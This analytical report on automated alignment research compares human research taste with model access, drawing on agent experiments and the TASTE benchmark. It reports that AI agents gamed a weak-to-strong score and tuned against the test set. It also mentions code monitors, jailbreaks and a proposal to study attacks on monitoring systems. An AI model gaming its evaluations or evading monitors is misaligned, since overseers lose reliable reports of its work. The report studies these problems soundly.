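# Human Research Judgment or Model Access: What Limits Automated Alignment Research

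## Automated alignment research and its two candidate bottlenecks

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend: to tell the truth, to refuse help with serious harm, and not to pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate. Some of it looks like ordinary machine learning, as when a researcher finds that a model flatters its users and retrains it until it stops. Some of it is closer to theory, such as working out how anyone could check the work of a system that understands the work better than they do. In automated alignment research, AI agents do a large share of the work. These agents are language models with tools, so they can search the literature, write and run code, train other models and choose their next step based on the results. An agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction is called an automated alignment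 researcher, or AAR.

Agents already do much of the routine work. Jan Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that by January of that year, Anthropic's Claude models were writing almost all of the company's research code, running standard training and evaluation jobs mostly by themselves, and doing most of the reading of transcripts (the long records of what a model did during a test). Whole projects are further off. In his moderate scenario, the researcher David Demitri Africa expects that by mid-2027 people could hand over open-ended experimental work in machine learning, but not a full research cycle.

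The motive for automating alignment research is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith worries that AI labour will soon accelerate the building of more capable AI, and that safety work will fall behind if it still depends on humans, who are slow and few. But handing work to agents does not remove every limit on progress. The obvious candidates for the remaining bottlenecks are human judgment about what to study and what to believe, and access to strong models and the compute (processing power) to experiment on them.

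### One project from question to conclusion

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten known faults in small language models, one fault at a time. One example is sycophancy, which they define as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

People chose the ten faults to study, picking ones that other researchers had studied widely and that a deployed model might plausibly show. They also set the rules for choosing which model to repair. They ruled out models that scored above 0.9 on a test, because too little was left to fix, and models that scored below 0.05, because these might lack the ability to do the task, which no alignment method would fix. The model chosen for sycophancy was Qwen3.5-2B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download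 its trained parameters, run it and retrain it.

Next, sycophancy had to become a number. The researchers took public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each before admitting it. They were looking for wrong labels, for overlap with the other benchmarks, and for cases where the model had merely misunderstood the test. Then they chose a formula. For each benchmark, the agent's method earns the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

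share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, so an agent gains nothing by improving on two tests and ignoring the third. For example, shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero. People use their own judgment to set this scoring rule before any agent starts.

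Four agents then survey the literature, and five AARs read the survey and one another's results. Each AAR proposes a method and writes it up before training anything. In a write-up on sycophancy, one AAR proposes asking the model a question and answering its reply with "Are you sure? I think it is ...". The model itself then produces two continuations, one that holds its position and one that gives in, and is trained to prefer the first. The AAR argues that imitating good answers only gives the model text to copy, whereas training on pairs also lowers the probability of giving in. A graduate student might make this kind of argument about mechanism.

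Each experiment takes about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a data-centre chip, and the agents can repeat the cycle for up to 48 hours. This stage requires little besides models and compute.

Checking is more mixed, because software runs the checks but people decided what would count as passing. A separate monitor, also a Claude model, reads the code for forbidden shortcuts such as training on benchmark data. The researchers also keep back a test that the agent never sees while it improves its method, to find out whether the gain is real. For sycophancy, this test consists of conversations in which the user keeps pushing back. In a later audit, a model invents new scenarios to provoke the fault. The passing criteria matter a good deal. Under the winning method, scores on a test of instruction-following fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but every method passed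 because the check could only detect a larger drop at that sample size.

The remaining step is to decide what the result shows about safety. The methods reduced the faults, including on the held-out tests, but Chen and colleagues caution that their tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and they did not examine whether the repairs survive extensive further training. Somebody has to weigh such a finding against everything else known about a model to reach an overall safety assessment, a judgment of how likely the model is to be dangerously misaligned, and more GPU time on this project would not supply that judgment.

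Access has hardly mattered so far because the models being repaired were small and public. But in another part of the same study, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a version saved partway through training. An outside group with the same idea would have needed Anthropic's cooperation to try it, even if the group had better research judgment.

### Taste, judgment, access and the binding constraint

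People in the industry talk about "research taste", which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes as an intuitive sense of which ideas might work. This report uses the term slightly more broadly, to mean skill at judging, before the results are in, which questions, methods and measures are worth pursuing. Research judgment is taste together with the skill of telling sound results from flawed ones. People can use one of these skills without the other. For example, the people who accepted the sycophancy benchmarks were using taste, and a reader who notices the drop in instruction-following is using the skill of evaluating results.

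Model access means what a researcher is allowed to do with a model. The most limited access lets a researcher send it questions and read the replies. Deeper access lets a researcher read the weights or change the training. Compute is a separate input, since a group may have the weights of a large model but be unable to afford the compute to train it.

The binding constraint is the input that would raise research output most if a group had a little more of it and the same amount of the others. If a group has forty ideas it believes in and GPU time for ten, another experienced researcher would only add an idea to the queue, while another GPU would let the group run another experiment, so compute binds. If agents have produced three hundred results and the staff can vet five a week, more GPUs would only add to the backlog, so vetting binds. These inputs are awkward to compare because they come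 in different units. Salaries and chips can both be measured in money, but the deeper kinds of access often have no price, because a developer either grants them or does not.

This test is different from asking which input matters more overall. Leike mentions an informal poll in which managers of alignment teams would have given up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The poll compares losing all of the tools with losing some of the people. A team that already has the tools might still gain very little from a second subscription and a great deal from one more good colleague.

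The bottleneck also changes as more of the research is automated. In the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that agents would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks before research output rose ten, a hundred or a thousand times. If people still do 1% of the work at their old speed and the other 99% takes no time, output can rise at most a hundredfold. If they still do 10%, it can rise at most tenfold. A task that takes up very little of a researcher's week today can therefore become the only limit on output later.

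### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Which tasks stay with people depends largely on how well anyone can check an agent's work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. A task is outcome-gradable if software can score success automatically and reliably. The search for a sycophancy method came close to being outcome-gradable once people had set the benchmarks and the formula.

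Fuzziness alone is not the trouble. Whether a photograph contains a bus is hard to reduce to rules, yet people judge it well and can train a model on their verdicts. The trouble lies with hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give three from alignment research:

- judging how far a measurable stand-in, such as an honesty test, tracks the thing one cares about;
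- combining many pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions;
- steering a body of research towards the directions worth funding.

They think alignment has more of this than ordinary AI development. A developer trying to improve a model's mathematics can test it on mathematics problems, but nobody can safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm to see whether it does.

Carlsmith sorts research in a similar way, with a useful middle category. "Number-go-up" work is judged by whether a metric improved, and normal science by whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions, while in conceptual research people have to rely on "just thinking about it". He puts much of alignment in the middle category, normal science, where there is no single score but experiments still constrain opinion, so he is hopeful about automating that part.

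In *Three types of automated alignment work*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work by its purpose. Empirical research is designing and running experiments, given some notion of the goal. Conceptual research is working out what the goal is and how to reach it. Direct work is making a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. He compares empirical work to science and direct work to engineering. Under this scheme, the sycophancy search is empirical, while the repair of the Claude checkpoint is closer to direct work.

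His least obvious choice is to classify the design of benchmarks and other measures as conceptual research. He grants that experimenters design their measures as they go, and that this is often the hardest part of their work, but he is sorting tasks by what automating them requires. An agent that can run capabilities experiments can also run alignment experiments, so he expects that skill to arrive without special effort. But there is no dependable signal that a measure has been chosen well, and it is easy to imagine agents automating all of empirical research except this choice. If that happens, experiments will take little effort and a good measure to aim them at will become more valuable, which is already roughly the situation in the sycophancy project.

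These boundaries are not clean, however. One commenter on *Alignment is not solved* points out that an agent writing a new codebase makes dozens of fuzzy judgment calls, such as what to plot and which patterns to flag, so nobody can isolate the judgment and inspect it. Another, commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, objects that normal science relies heavily on conceptual work. Both objections seem right. Human judgment is concentrated at the start and end of a project, but agents exercise some judgment of their own in the middle, mostly unobserved.

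### Which input is scarce, and where that leaves the experts

The published positions differ partly because their authors have different stages of research in mind.

- Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, hold that human researchers are the bottleneck today, because there are more exciting directions than people to pursue them.
- Anthropic suggests that agents may make up for poor taste by trying a great many ideas cheaply, in which case the bottleneck could shift to evaluating what they find.
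- Leike allows that taste may resist automation, but expects large gains even so from automating the engineering around it.
- Bowkis and colleagues locate the danger in hard-to-supervise judgment, which they regard as unreliable in humans too.
- Cotton-Barratt expects cheap experiments to raise the value of specifying what to measure.
- *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a hand-built reproduction of the misbehaviour behind an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, counts human effort and compute as bottlenecks together.
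- Carlsmith warns that even a capable automated researcher may not be enough if nobody gives it sufficient time, compute and staff.

It can also be argued that model access is the constraint, because some questions, like those in the experiment on the Claude checkpoint, concern models that only their developer has.

Whether judgment or model access is the bottleneck affects where safety experts can be useful. If judgment is scarce, people who have it may stay valuable at a university, a government institute or a small non-profit in any country. If access is scarce, working at or near a frontier developer may matter much more. Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

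Neither inference necessarily holds. Good judgment may depend on experience with the newest models. Chen and colleagues observe that some failures have no benchmark yet because they are new in frontier models, and an expert who never sees such a model has little chance of noticing them. Developers can also give outsiders access to a model on agreed terms, and many questions can be studied without anything secret. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that all the projects in its fellows programme used open-weight models, so researchers supported by a frontier developer were experimenting on systems that anyone could download.

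## Searching for methods when success can be scored

Much of the case that human judgment is becoming less scarce rests on two experiments from 2026. In both, people fixed a score and left AI agents to search for training methods that raised it, and the agents beat human researchers. The results differ on whether agents do better when people tell them where to start looking. That comparison is close to the most direct test in either experiment of whether human taste still helps at this stage.

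### Weak teachers and strong students

The first experiment, from April, took up a problem posed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024). Developers train current models partly on human judgments of their output, and this will work less well once models behave in ways too complex for people to evaluate. Nobody can yet test this on a superhuman model, so researchers use a small model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the superhuman model. The small model (the weak teacher) labels a set of examples, some incorrectly, and the larger model (the strong student) trains on those labels. If the training succeeds, the student outperforms its teacher because its existing knowledge keeps it from learning some of the errors.

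Wen and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion, and had them predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has a PGR of 0.5. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0.

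Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Then nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel, each with its own sandbox and the code for the human baselines. They could post findings to a shared forum, reuse one another's code, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Nobody prescribed a sequence of steps. After five days and about 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method scored 0.97. The search cost roughly $18,000 in API calls and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

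A person might well have tried some of the agents' methods. One of them, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then continues on the full set at half the learning rate. Others are odder, such as Overlap Density, which has a PGR of 0.75. It scores each example using the student's internal representations before any training. Examples score higher if their label agrees with the labels of similar examples and can be predicted from the student's own representation, and the lower-scoring half is discarded.

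Many of the directions that succeeded were ones Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. If they had used their own taste to prune the list, they would have lost some good results. But they don't report how many of the directions they expected to fail did fail, so this anecdote doesn't measure how good their taste is.

The 0.97 somewhat overstates how well the agents did. They could submit as often as they liked, which in effect let them tune against the test set, and they found several ways to game the score. Results on new data are a better guide. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse. Applying one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 produced no detectable improvement.

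### What the starting directions did

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. Each agent in the directed team started from a different research direction, while agents in the undirected team chose their own. The directed team improved faster and finished higher. Anthropic puts the undirected team's result at almost triple the human baseline of 0.23, which would be a little under 0.7. That is roughly 60% of the improvement from 0.23 to 0.97.

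The researchers attribute the difference to "entropy collapse", in which parallel agents converge on a few ideas. To track it, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and ensembles. They then computed the Shannon entropy of the agents' spread across the families at each moment:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If all nine agents are in one family, H is 0 bits. If five are in one family and four in another, H is about 1 bit, and if each agent is in a different family, it is about 3.2 bits. The undirected agents soon concentrated in a few families, including self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out.

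The nine agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, so they presumably tend to try the same idea first. The shared forum then shows all of them what is scoring well, which could keep them on that idea. When all nine work on one idea, they put more effort into it but don't explore alternatives.

Anthropic gave the agents vague directions, recommending that one use interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) and that another think about reweighting the data. When Wen and colleagues instead had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, performance dropped sharply. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, so the ideas lacked variety before the search began. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted compute they would otherwise have redirected at the first bad sign.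 These comparisons come from development runs, which the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

Whether the directed team's advantage can be credited to human taste depends partly on who wrote the directions. The researchers assigned them, but Anthropic does not say whether a person or Claude drafted the list. In the newsletter *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) credits humans with proposing the research directions and calls this their only meaningful role. That understates their contribution, because people also chose the problem, the models and the score, and put a lot of work into removing shortcuts from the data.

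Even if a person wrote every line, the directions don't contain much research taste. "Use interpretability tools" doesn't predict which method will win, and Claude could probably have written nine directions that general. The researchers contributed the decision to keep the agents apart, which is a judgment about how to run a search and involves little judgment about where the answer lies. A third team, with directions drafted by Claude or drawn at random from the eleven families, would have helped show whether it mattered that a person wrote them. The pool of specific ideas can't show this, because it changed the level of detail as well as the author.

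### Ten faults and thirty human ideas

The sycophancy example came from the second experiment, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner first published in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "Reliably" from the title and added "Well-characterized". The new title is fairer because all ten faults could already be measured with public benchmarks. Even in the August abstract, they claimed only that automating research on well-characterized failures may be practical in the near term.

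Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, measured on three to five benchmarks per fault. The best method for each fault also beat the untrained model on the held-out test.

To compare this with what experienced people would propose, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers through the data company Surge AI, covering seven of the ten faults. Every participant had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify a training objective, the data sources and the procedure for generating data. They could use AI assistants for searching and writing, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each submission, and Chen and colleagues implemented every accepted idea and ran the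 training three times with different random seeds.

The best agent method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven faults. The agents' search overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but three of the faults were easy wins because no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in API inference, and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents running for 6.4 hours would therefore cost at most about $130 in inference, compared with up to $1,200 for one eight-hour human idea. The $4 excludes GPUs, which the April figure of $22 included, so the two figures do not show that agents became five times cheaper in four months. In the April study, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have cost $16,800 at the $150 rate, close to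 the $18,000 spent on the agents. The agents got much further on that task for similar money.

It is unclear how much the human comparison shows, because the people submitted a plan and never saw a result, while the agents could try something, look at the score and try again. This difference matters more than usual under the geometric mean, where one failed benchmark wipes out the whole score. One participant chose a more conservative training objective because of this risk. A researcher with a GPU could have caught many such failures in an afternoon, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

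The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be expected to be about 8 points above the true value. There were only about four human ideas per fault, and the best of four would be expected to be about 3 points above it. The held-out tests show that the agents' gains are real, but they don't remove this bias from the comparison.

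The participants were also not necessarily the strongest people in the field. Chen and colleagues note that researchers at frontier developers may have more time, resources and incentive to come up with something better.

The headline numbers can mislead. For deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human researchers closed 20%. But the agents' figure uses the best method from each run, while the human figure is an average over the human proposals. Anthropic also writes that Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller lead.

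The two best ideas for deception were similar. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly, using its own honest answers as targets. The human idea concentrates training on prompts where the model gives in. The agent's method adds pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a false statement and the other a true one, so that the model learns to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. This difference seems to come less from taste than from the agent having seen where its first attempt went wrong.

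### Starting agents from human ideas

A second use of the 30 human ideas is more informative about taste, because agents do the iterating in both groups. Chen and colleagues launched 30 runs that each started from one human idea, and another 30, on the same faults and models, in which the agents chose their own direction. In the first group, the prompt told agents to implement the idea faithfully, then improve on it. They could add other techniques, and could drop the idea if a different mechanism clearly won after a fair trial.

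The two groups performed about equally well. One more idea from an experienced researcher added almost nothing to these teams' results, so a lack of such ideas was not what limited them.

This does not mean that human ideas are worthless, since both groups began with a survey of the published literature, written by people who had spent years on these problems. Chen and colleagues state that the experiment compares only who sets the direction and does not test whether human ideas help. The survey may well matter. In a separate test on sycophancy without internet access, agents with a stored literature review closed 29.4% of the gap, while agents without one closed 20.7%. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than this difference.

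The agents relied on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an established approach. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The human ideas were not obviously more original. When language models rated novelty on a scale of 1 to 100, the human ideas for these two faults scored 36 and 41, and the agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42. If both draw on the same papers and differ from them to a similar degree, it is not surprising that starting from human ideas or the agents' own makes little difference.

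### Why guidance helped once

Directions helped a good deal in April, but human ideas did not help in August. The most obvious difference is that agents received vague directions in April and full proposals in August. A full proposal commits an agent's early attempts to someone else's details, while a vague direction leaves it free to find the version that works. This fits the April finding that specific ideas from Claude made things worse. But the human ideas in August did not make things worse, and the prompt allowed agents to abandon them.

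The main August comparison gave all five agents in a team the same human idea, so the idea could not have helped by making the agents' methods more varied. Chen and colleagues tested that possibility separately, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). They compared teams with no human idea, teams sharing one idea, and teams with a different idea for each of the five agents, running each kind seven times. The teams with five ideas started out more varied, at 1.9 bits of entropy against 1.5 for teams sharing an idea, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, with most attempts in one family of methods. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, by a margin well within the noise.

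This is a fairly direct replication of the April set-up with a different result, and there are several possible reasons:

- The August agents ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may need less help in choosing where to look.
- They had the literature survey from the start. Wen and colleagues describe no such stage, so the April directions may have done some of the work that the survey did later.
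- The April result comes from one team of each kind. Given how much repeated runs varied in August, some of the difference between the directed and undirected teams could be luck.
- The problems are different. Researchers have been working on jailbreaks for years, and it may do little harm for every agent to converge on an approach that the literature already favours. Weak-to-strong supervision is less settled, so early convergence is more likely to be convergence on the wrong thing.

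The last of these seems the most plausible main cause, but neither study tests it. A test would require running the newer model on the weak-to-strong problem with and without directions, and with and without a survey, several times per condition.

### Taste, diversity and the number of attempts

Wen and colleagues suggest that what people call taste may be diversity. If taste means picking directions that turn out well, they argue, a search may not need it, only enough different attempts. An approach that sounds elegant can still perform worse than a simple one.

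A large number of attempts can make up for poor taste. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A researcher with good taste, whose ideas work one time in five, has a 59% chance of at least one success after four attempts. An agent whose ideas work one time in fifty has a 95% chance after 150. But the formula assumes that attempts are independent, so the agent's ideas need to be diverse. If the 150 attempts are all variations on one bad idea, the agent has had something closer to one attempt.

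The August results give the diversity explanation only weak support. Across the ten faults, the variety of ideas stayed roughly flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. Runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter. Chen and colleagues point out that this is the exploratory phase, but most searches make their largest gains early with or without exploration, so the timing is weak evidence for the diversity explanation.

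Requiring agents to use original methods had mixed effects. In two extra runs, an agent could train a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently surprising. Scores on the target benchmarks matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. In the later audit, done with a tool called Petri, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy.

Choosing the right kind of method matters. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with some options removed. Agents that could only train the model to imitate written answers closed at most 4.5% of the gap when they were free to build their own data, and 6.0% when they had to copy answers from public datasets. Adding one technique, in which the model learns to match the output probabilities of another version of itself, raised the best result to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the best result was 26.4%. These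 results also come from single runs. A lab would want someone with good research taste to choose between these kinds of methods, and here the choice made a nearly sixfold difference, but the unrestricted agents chose well with the help of the literature and a score.

In the April development runs, agents that planned their own work often began with a small experiment to test an assumption, and committed to full training only if it held. Wen and colleagues contrast this with evolutionary search, which keeps and mutates ideas according to their scores alone. If training becomes unstable and the score collapses, evolutionary search may discard the whole approach, whereas an agent can read the training log, find the faulty setting and try again. This is a modest form of research judgment on the agent's part. The agents had some taste as well as a great many attempts and quick feedback on each,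 so "volume instead of taste" does not quite describe what happened.

All of this depends on attempts being as quick as the half-hour training runs in August. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will show up only after a model has worked as an agent for days, and only across many such runs. A team that can make only four attempts at a problem like that is in the same position as the human researcher in the example above, and it matters a great deal whether its ideas work one time in five or one time in fifty.

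Making more attempts also stops helping at some point. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to repair ten faults at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. They found their best method 80 hours before the end and then submitted 112 more, none of which improved on it.

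## Choosing research questions when there is no score

In both 2026 experiments, people had decided what to work on before the agents started, and the agents had a score to raise. There is no such score for deciding what to work on, and a group choosing between a study of how models hide their reasoning and a study of how attackers get past a monitor may not know for years whether it chose well. If human judgment is the scarce input anywhere, it is likely to be here. The evidence mostly supports that, but it also suggests that experts judge research proposals rather unreliably.

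### How the TASTE benchmark works

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built what they describe as the first benchmark of whether models can evaluate AI safety research. The benchmark shows a model two research proposals and checks whether it picks the one an experienced researcher preferred. The work came out of Anthropic's fellows programme.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to fellows. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 came up with a question that might have prompted it, such as why a model that resists attacks in testing still falls for new ones in deployment. The researchers discarded some of these questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and a grader built on the same model kept the best of every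 four. From those, an agent chose three per question, favouring variety and resemblance to the human-written proposals, which left 135.

One of them would test whether a model that has worked under a monitoring system is better at attacking it. The experimenter would give one attacker only the system's specification and another the specification plus transcripts of its own earlier runs, then compare how often each succeeds.

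Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal, and another hour to discuss them.

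To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. That researcher's preference is the correct answer. Because one proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs, they limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In 74 pairs the proposals answer different questions, and in 18 they answer the same one.

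### How far experts agree

When the researchers scored proposals alone, they agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The recorded discussions partly explain why. In 23% of disagreements, the two people had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know the relevant earlier work. A model classified the disagreements, so these shares are approximate.

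Agreement with other researchers' preferences rose to 68% for scores that researchers gave with strong confidence after discussion. It was 59% for strongly confident scores from before the discussion, and only 49% for scores at all confidence levels after it. Averaging the two partners' initial scores gave 57%. I think talking a proposal through shows people which of their opinions deserve confidence, but the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

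Baig and colleagues put human agreement at 77% for the 92 pairs in the benchmark. Often no other single researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed that proposal with the person who set the answer, and compared the two scores. Seven pairs came out as ties, which left 85. Agreement is 83% on pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, but there are only 50 of these. The 77% is probably a slight underestimate, because the two scores could come from different researchers, and one may mark more harshly than the other.

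Both figures apply to cases that a confident researcher found clear-cut. For a first reading of an ordinary pair of proposals, 53% is the better estimate.

Low agreement does not have to mean that the researchers lack skill. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers then agree with this probability:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

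If researchers' errors are independent, researchers who are right 62% of the time would agree on only 53% of pairs, and those who are right 87% of the time would agree on 77%. So the first-reading scores could contain a weak but real signal. But if researchers share a mistaken preference for projects that sound novel, their errors are not independent, and they will often agree on the wrong answer.

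The benchmark also relies mostly on three of its ten raters, who supplied 79 of the 92 answers. One of them supplied 38. Other researchers' scores agree reasonably well with those answers, but a model whose choices happened to match one person's preferences would still score a good deal higher.

### How the models did

Baig and colleagues asked 19 models to predict what a particular researcher had preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%. Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, even though both are among the strongest models at general agentic work. In a second version, the models gave their own opinions instead of predicting a researcher's.

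| Model | Released | Predicting the researcher | Own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56% | 62% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41% | 45% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 55% | 55% |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% | 62% |

With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models is nearly meaningless. If 19 models guessed at random and independently, the luckiest would be expected to score about 60%, which is what Fable 5 scored. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between the models' average of 52% and the researchers' 77%.

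Opus 5 scored near chance when predicting a named stranger's opinion, and 11 points higher when giving its own. The difference is a reason not to read too much into the near-chance score, because predicting what a stranger thinks is a different skill from judging research.

The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may also make the test unusually hard for models. A model had already discarded three-quarters of the ideas as weaker, so the differences among the rest are more likely to be ones that models miss. A model sorting unfiltered ideas for a research group might agree with the group's staff more often than these scores suggest.

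Models did especially badly when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same question. Researchers and models had the same instructions to judge a proposal's merits and not how well it answered the question, but models often ignored them. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs.

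This looks like a fixable fault. Fable 5's 69% on the different-question pairs is not far below the researchers' 76%, but it is a best case, because hiding the question also lowered the model's score on those pairs, to 61%. On the 52 pairs left after removing the four most repeated proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. The true gap could be anywhere from small to large.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated closely with their own overall preferences, but only barely with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), but had almost no bearing on the models' own choices. So the models could often tell which proposal was more novel, but gave this little weight.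 Part of the gap between the models' and researchers' preferences may therefore be a difference in priorities, which is easier to train away than an inability to recognize novelty. These results don't show whether the researchers are right to care so much about novelty.

Models did less badly in a small trial in a real selection meeting. In December 2025, the researchers entered two model-written proposals, which humans had picked as the best of 40, in the competition for places in the fellows programme. The people ranking the proposals did not know that a model had written any of them. Of the 74 proposals, one of the model's came last and the other came 37th.

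### Forecasts that results can check

TASTE measures agreement with experts. Nobody has carried out the 50 proposals to see which the field would learn the most from, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right. Testing foresight requires ideas that somebody has already tried, with the results hidden from the forecaster.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) built such a test for machine-learning research. It compared 25 human experts with a system that combined a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and an agent that retrieves relevant papers. On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time and beat the experts by a large margin. It was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, some of which came from an AI system. Testing on unpublished ideas is important because a model may have read about published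 results during training, which would make its forecasts look better than they are. Wen, Si and colleagues also checked that the system was not relying on superficial clues, such as how complicated an idea sounded.

An accuracy of 64% is useful for deciding which experiments to run first, but it still means that more than a third of the predictions are wrong. The experts' poor predictions are more surprising, but they fit two other results. In the April experiment, some methods worked that the researchers had expected to fail, and in the August runs, starting from human ideas gave no advantage. If experts are poor at predicting which method will work best, their advantage over agents probably lies in deciding which problem is worth solving.

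This kind of foresight also seems fairly easy to train. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a large dataset of paired ideas, built from papers and from public leaderboards that record how well each method performed. Small models trained on these comparisons matched or outperformed frontier models. However, the paper lists substantial limitations: the leaderboard records contain errors, the data cover only language processing, and the experiments do not establish how much the forecasts help someone choose ideas in practice.

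Alignment researchers could collect similar data. Each of the August searches produced around 150 scored methods, including the failures that published papers tend to leave out. A model trained on such records might learn which repairs are likely to work for a known fault, but it would not learn which faults to look for, because someone had already chosen the fault before each record began.

The available training signals are much worse for choosing problems. Baig and colleagues note that others have used citations and publication decisions as measures of taste. Citations partly reflect fashion, and a study showing that a popular safety method fails may be more valuable than its citation count indicates. Expert preferences are a closer measure of taste, but a model trained on them would also learn the experts' blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem with hard-to-supervise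 tasks, and collecting more ratings from the same kind of expert would not remove it. Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE mainly to test models that developers have trained in other ways.

### Whether the gap is closing

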